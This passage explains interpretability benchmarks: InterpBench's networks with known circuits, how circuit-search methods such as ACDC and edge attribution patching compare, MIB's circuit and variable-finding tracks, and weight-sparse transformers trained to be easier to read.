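If the intended circuit includes only h₁, this network passes the interchange test. Copying h₁ from a source input s gives 3s + 2, because h₂ and h₃ still cancel. But copying h₂ alone changes the output by s − x, even though h₂ is outside the intended circuit. The strictness error penalises this effect.

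InterpBench contains 86 such transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for choosing a name. The 16 main models scored 100% on both intervention tests on validation data. For 69 later models, the researchers intervened simultaneously on several components that had no role, because a network might otherwise learn backups that take over when a single component is changed.

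Even these circuits are known only relative to the interventions used in training. A component that outputs the same constant on every input passes the strictness test, because replacing its output on one input with its output on another changes nothing. Setting that output to zero can still change the network's answer, and zeroing some components outside the circuits did have large effects.

Averaging also caused problems when the researchers applied it to all the components outside a circuit at once. If the circuit alone produced the network's output, accuracy should have stayed near 100%, but it ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On the "x" counting task, no output stayed within 0.05 of the right fraction, and only 84% stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a drastic intervention can push activations outside their normal range. Whatever the cause,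 someone who judged this circuit by that faithfulness score would have rejected an explanation that the network had been trained to satisfy.

### How well searches recover a known circuit

A circuit search usually gives every connection a score and keeps those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false connections but also true ones. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, because it measures the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

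Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on their 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output and cuts each connection whose removal has little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version, EAP with integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two inputs. The other two methods learn which components or connections they can switch off.

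ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP with integrated gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen plain EAP score about 91% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and the search that switches off components, but this one did. But on a network that checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, only plain EAP did worse than ACDC.

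### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended such comparisons to language models. It has four main tasks: choosing a name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. Its language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, trained in the style of InterpBench, has a known circuit for choosing a name.

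One track compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness f by the logit difference between two answers, on a scale where 0 is the model with every component ablated and 1 is the whole model. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of connections kept, and combines the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR is higher for circuits that perform better, while CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's. If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, above the 1 that a perfect match would score, but CMD would be 0.2 instead of 0. A search can raise CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, so CMD is the better measure for explaining everything the model does.

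EAP with integrated gradients was the best method overall on the language models. But these scores show only how well circuits reproduce behaviour, and they can disagree with the results on the known circuit:

| Method | AUC-ROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for choosing a name in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
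| Plain EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching came closest to GPT-2's behaviour but ranked the known connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors without intervening, recovered the known circuit fairly well but matched GPT-2's behaviour poorly. Even the best method ranked a false connection above a true one about 19% of the time. These figures come from only one network with a known circuit, so small differences between methods mean little.

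The other track compares methods for finding a variable. Contestants submit a reversible map of the activations and say which of the new coordinates hold the variable. The benchmark scores each submission by IIA. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base question has choices A to D, and the source question has choices P to S, with P correct. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer A, while copying the letter should make it answer P.

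These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B at each method's best layer, including a task about facts such as which country a city is in:

| Method | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 91% | 64% | 65% |
| Selected coordinates of the original vector | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65% | 57% | 55% |
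| Whole vector | 68% | 53% | 45% |

DAS did best in all three columns, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the original coordinates. DAS had one advantage, because it learns its directions for the variable being tested, whereas the autoencoders learned theirs without information about the task.

Nobody knows whether the language models follow these algorithms. The low score for the carried 1 might mean that the methods failed to find the variable, or that Llama has no such variable. If it has none, a method with a higher score would be worse, because it would have found something that isn't there.

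Entries to a public competition later that year increased that risk. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that adding nonlinear steps to DAS raised the best score for finding the variable for a city's country from 64% to 79%. They warn that flexible maps may find variables that are absent from the model, and they call for more controls. A network known to lack a variable would be a suitable control, because any high score for that variable would be a false positive.

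Entries in the circuit track also improved on several earlier scores, for example by combining searches or discarding connections whose effects changed direction between samples. No method scored best on both measures. One that traced whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 for choosing a name in GPT-2 small but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen. The published results don't include scores for any of the new circuit methods on the network with the known circuit, so they don't show whether the improvements came from finding more true connections.

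### Networks trained to be easier to read

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains networks on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. The networks learn their own rules, so nobody knows the circuits in advance, but each unit has only a few connections for researchers to follow.

The researchers chose simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activations while keeping the error low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. In the quotation circuit, one unit detects an opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

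The researchers tested whether a circuit was sufficient by ablating everything else, and whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit. The sufficiency result is partly a product of the search, which was for units that could do the task alone. The necessity test adds evidence because, like Wang's completeness test, it can reveal a second circuit.

The earlier nested-brackets example is stronger evidence because the researchers used that circuit to predict a failure. The compiled "x" counter outputs an average, which fades over a long text, falling to 0.01 if 99 other tokens follow a single "x".

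At a fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes the networks easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger networks offer a better trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

### Whether the results transfer

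An objection to all these tests is that compiled and sparse networks are unlike the ones people want to understand. A method might succeed on a compiled network only because each variable has its own dimension. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests a minimum bar, and suggest rotating the activations so that methods can't rely on this layout. An ordinary network might also use a different algorithm from a sparse network trained on the same task. OpenAI's researchers have tried to link sparse networks to existing ordinary ones, but they describe the results as preliminary.

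Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks are more realistic than compiled ones. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds, their networks' accuracy correlated at 0.80 with that of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. The distribution of their networks' weights also looked more like that of normally trained networks. But similar weights and similar results with one search method don't establish similar mechanisms. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, while a language model's components serve many.

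Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is still useful, because a method that can't recover accurate circuits in these small networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This is persuasive for methods that are supposed to work on any transformer, but less so when something peculiar to the test causes the failure. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to score perfectly on both intervention tests. The small gradients could explain why plain EAP did so badly there, even though it came close to the best scores on several of MIB's language models.

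Some methods are designed for problems that the test networks don't have. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the test networks had too few features for a meaningful test. They propose training networks that contain many known circuits, to check whether a method can separate circuits that share components.
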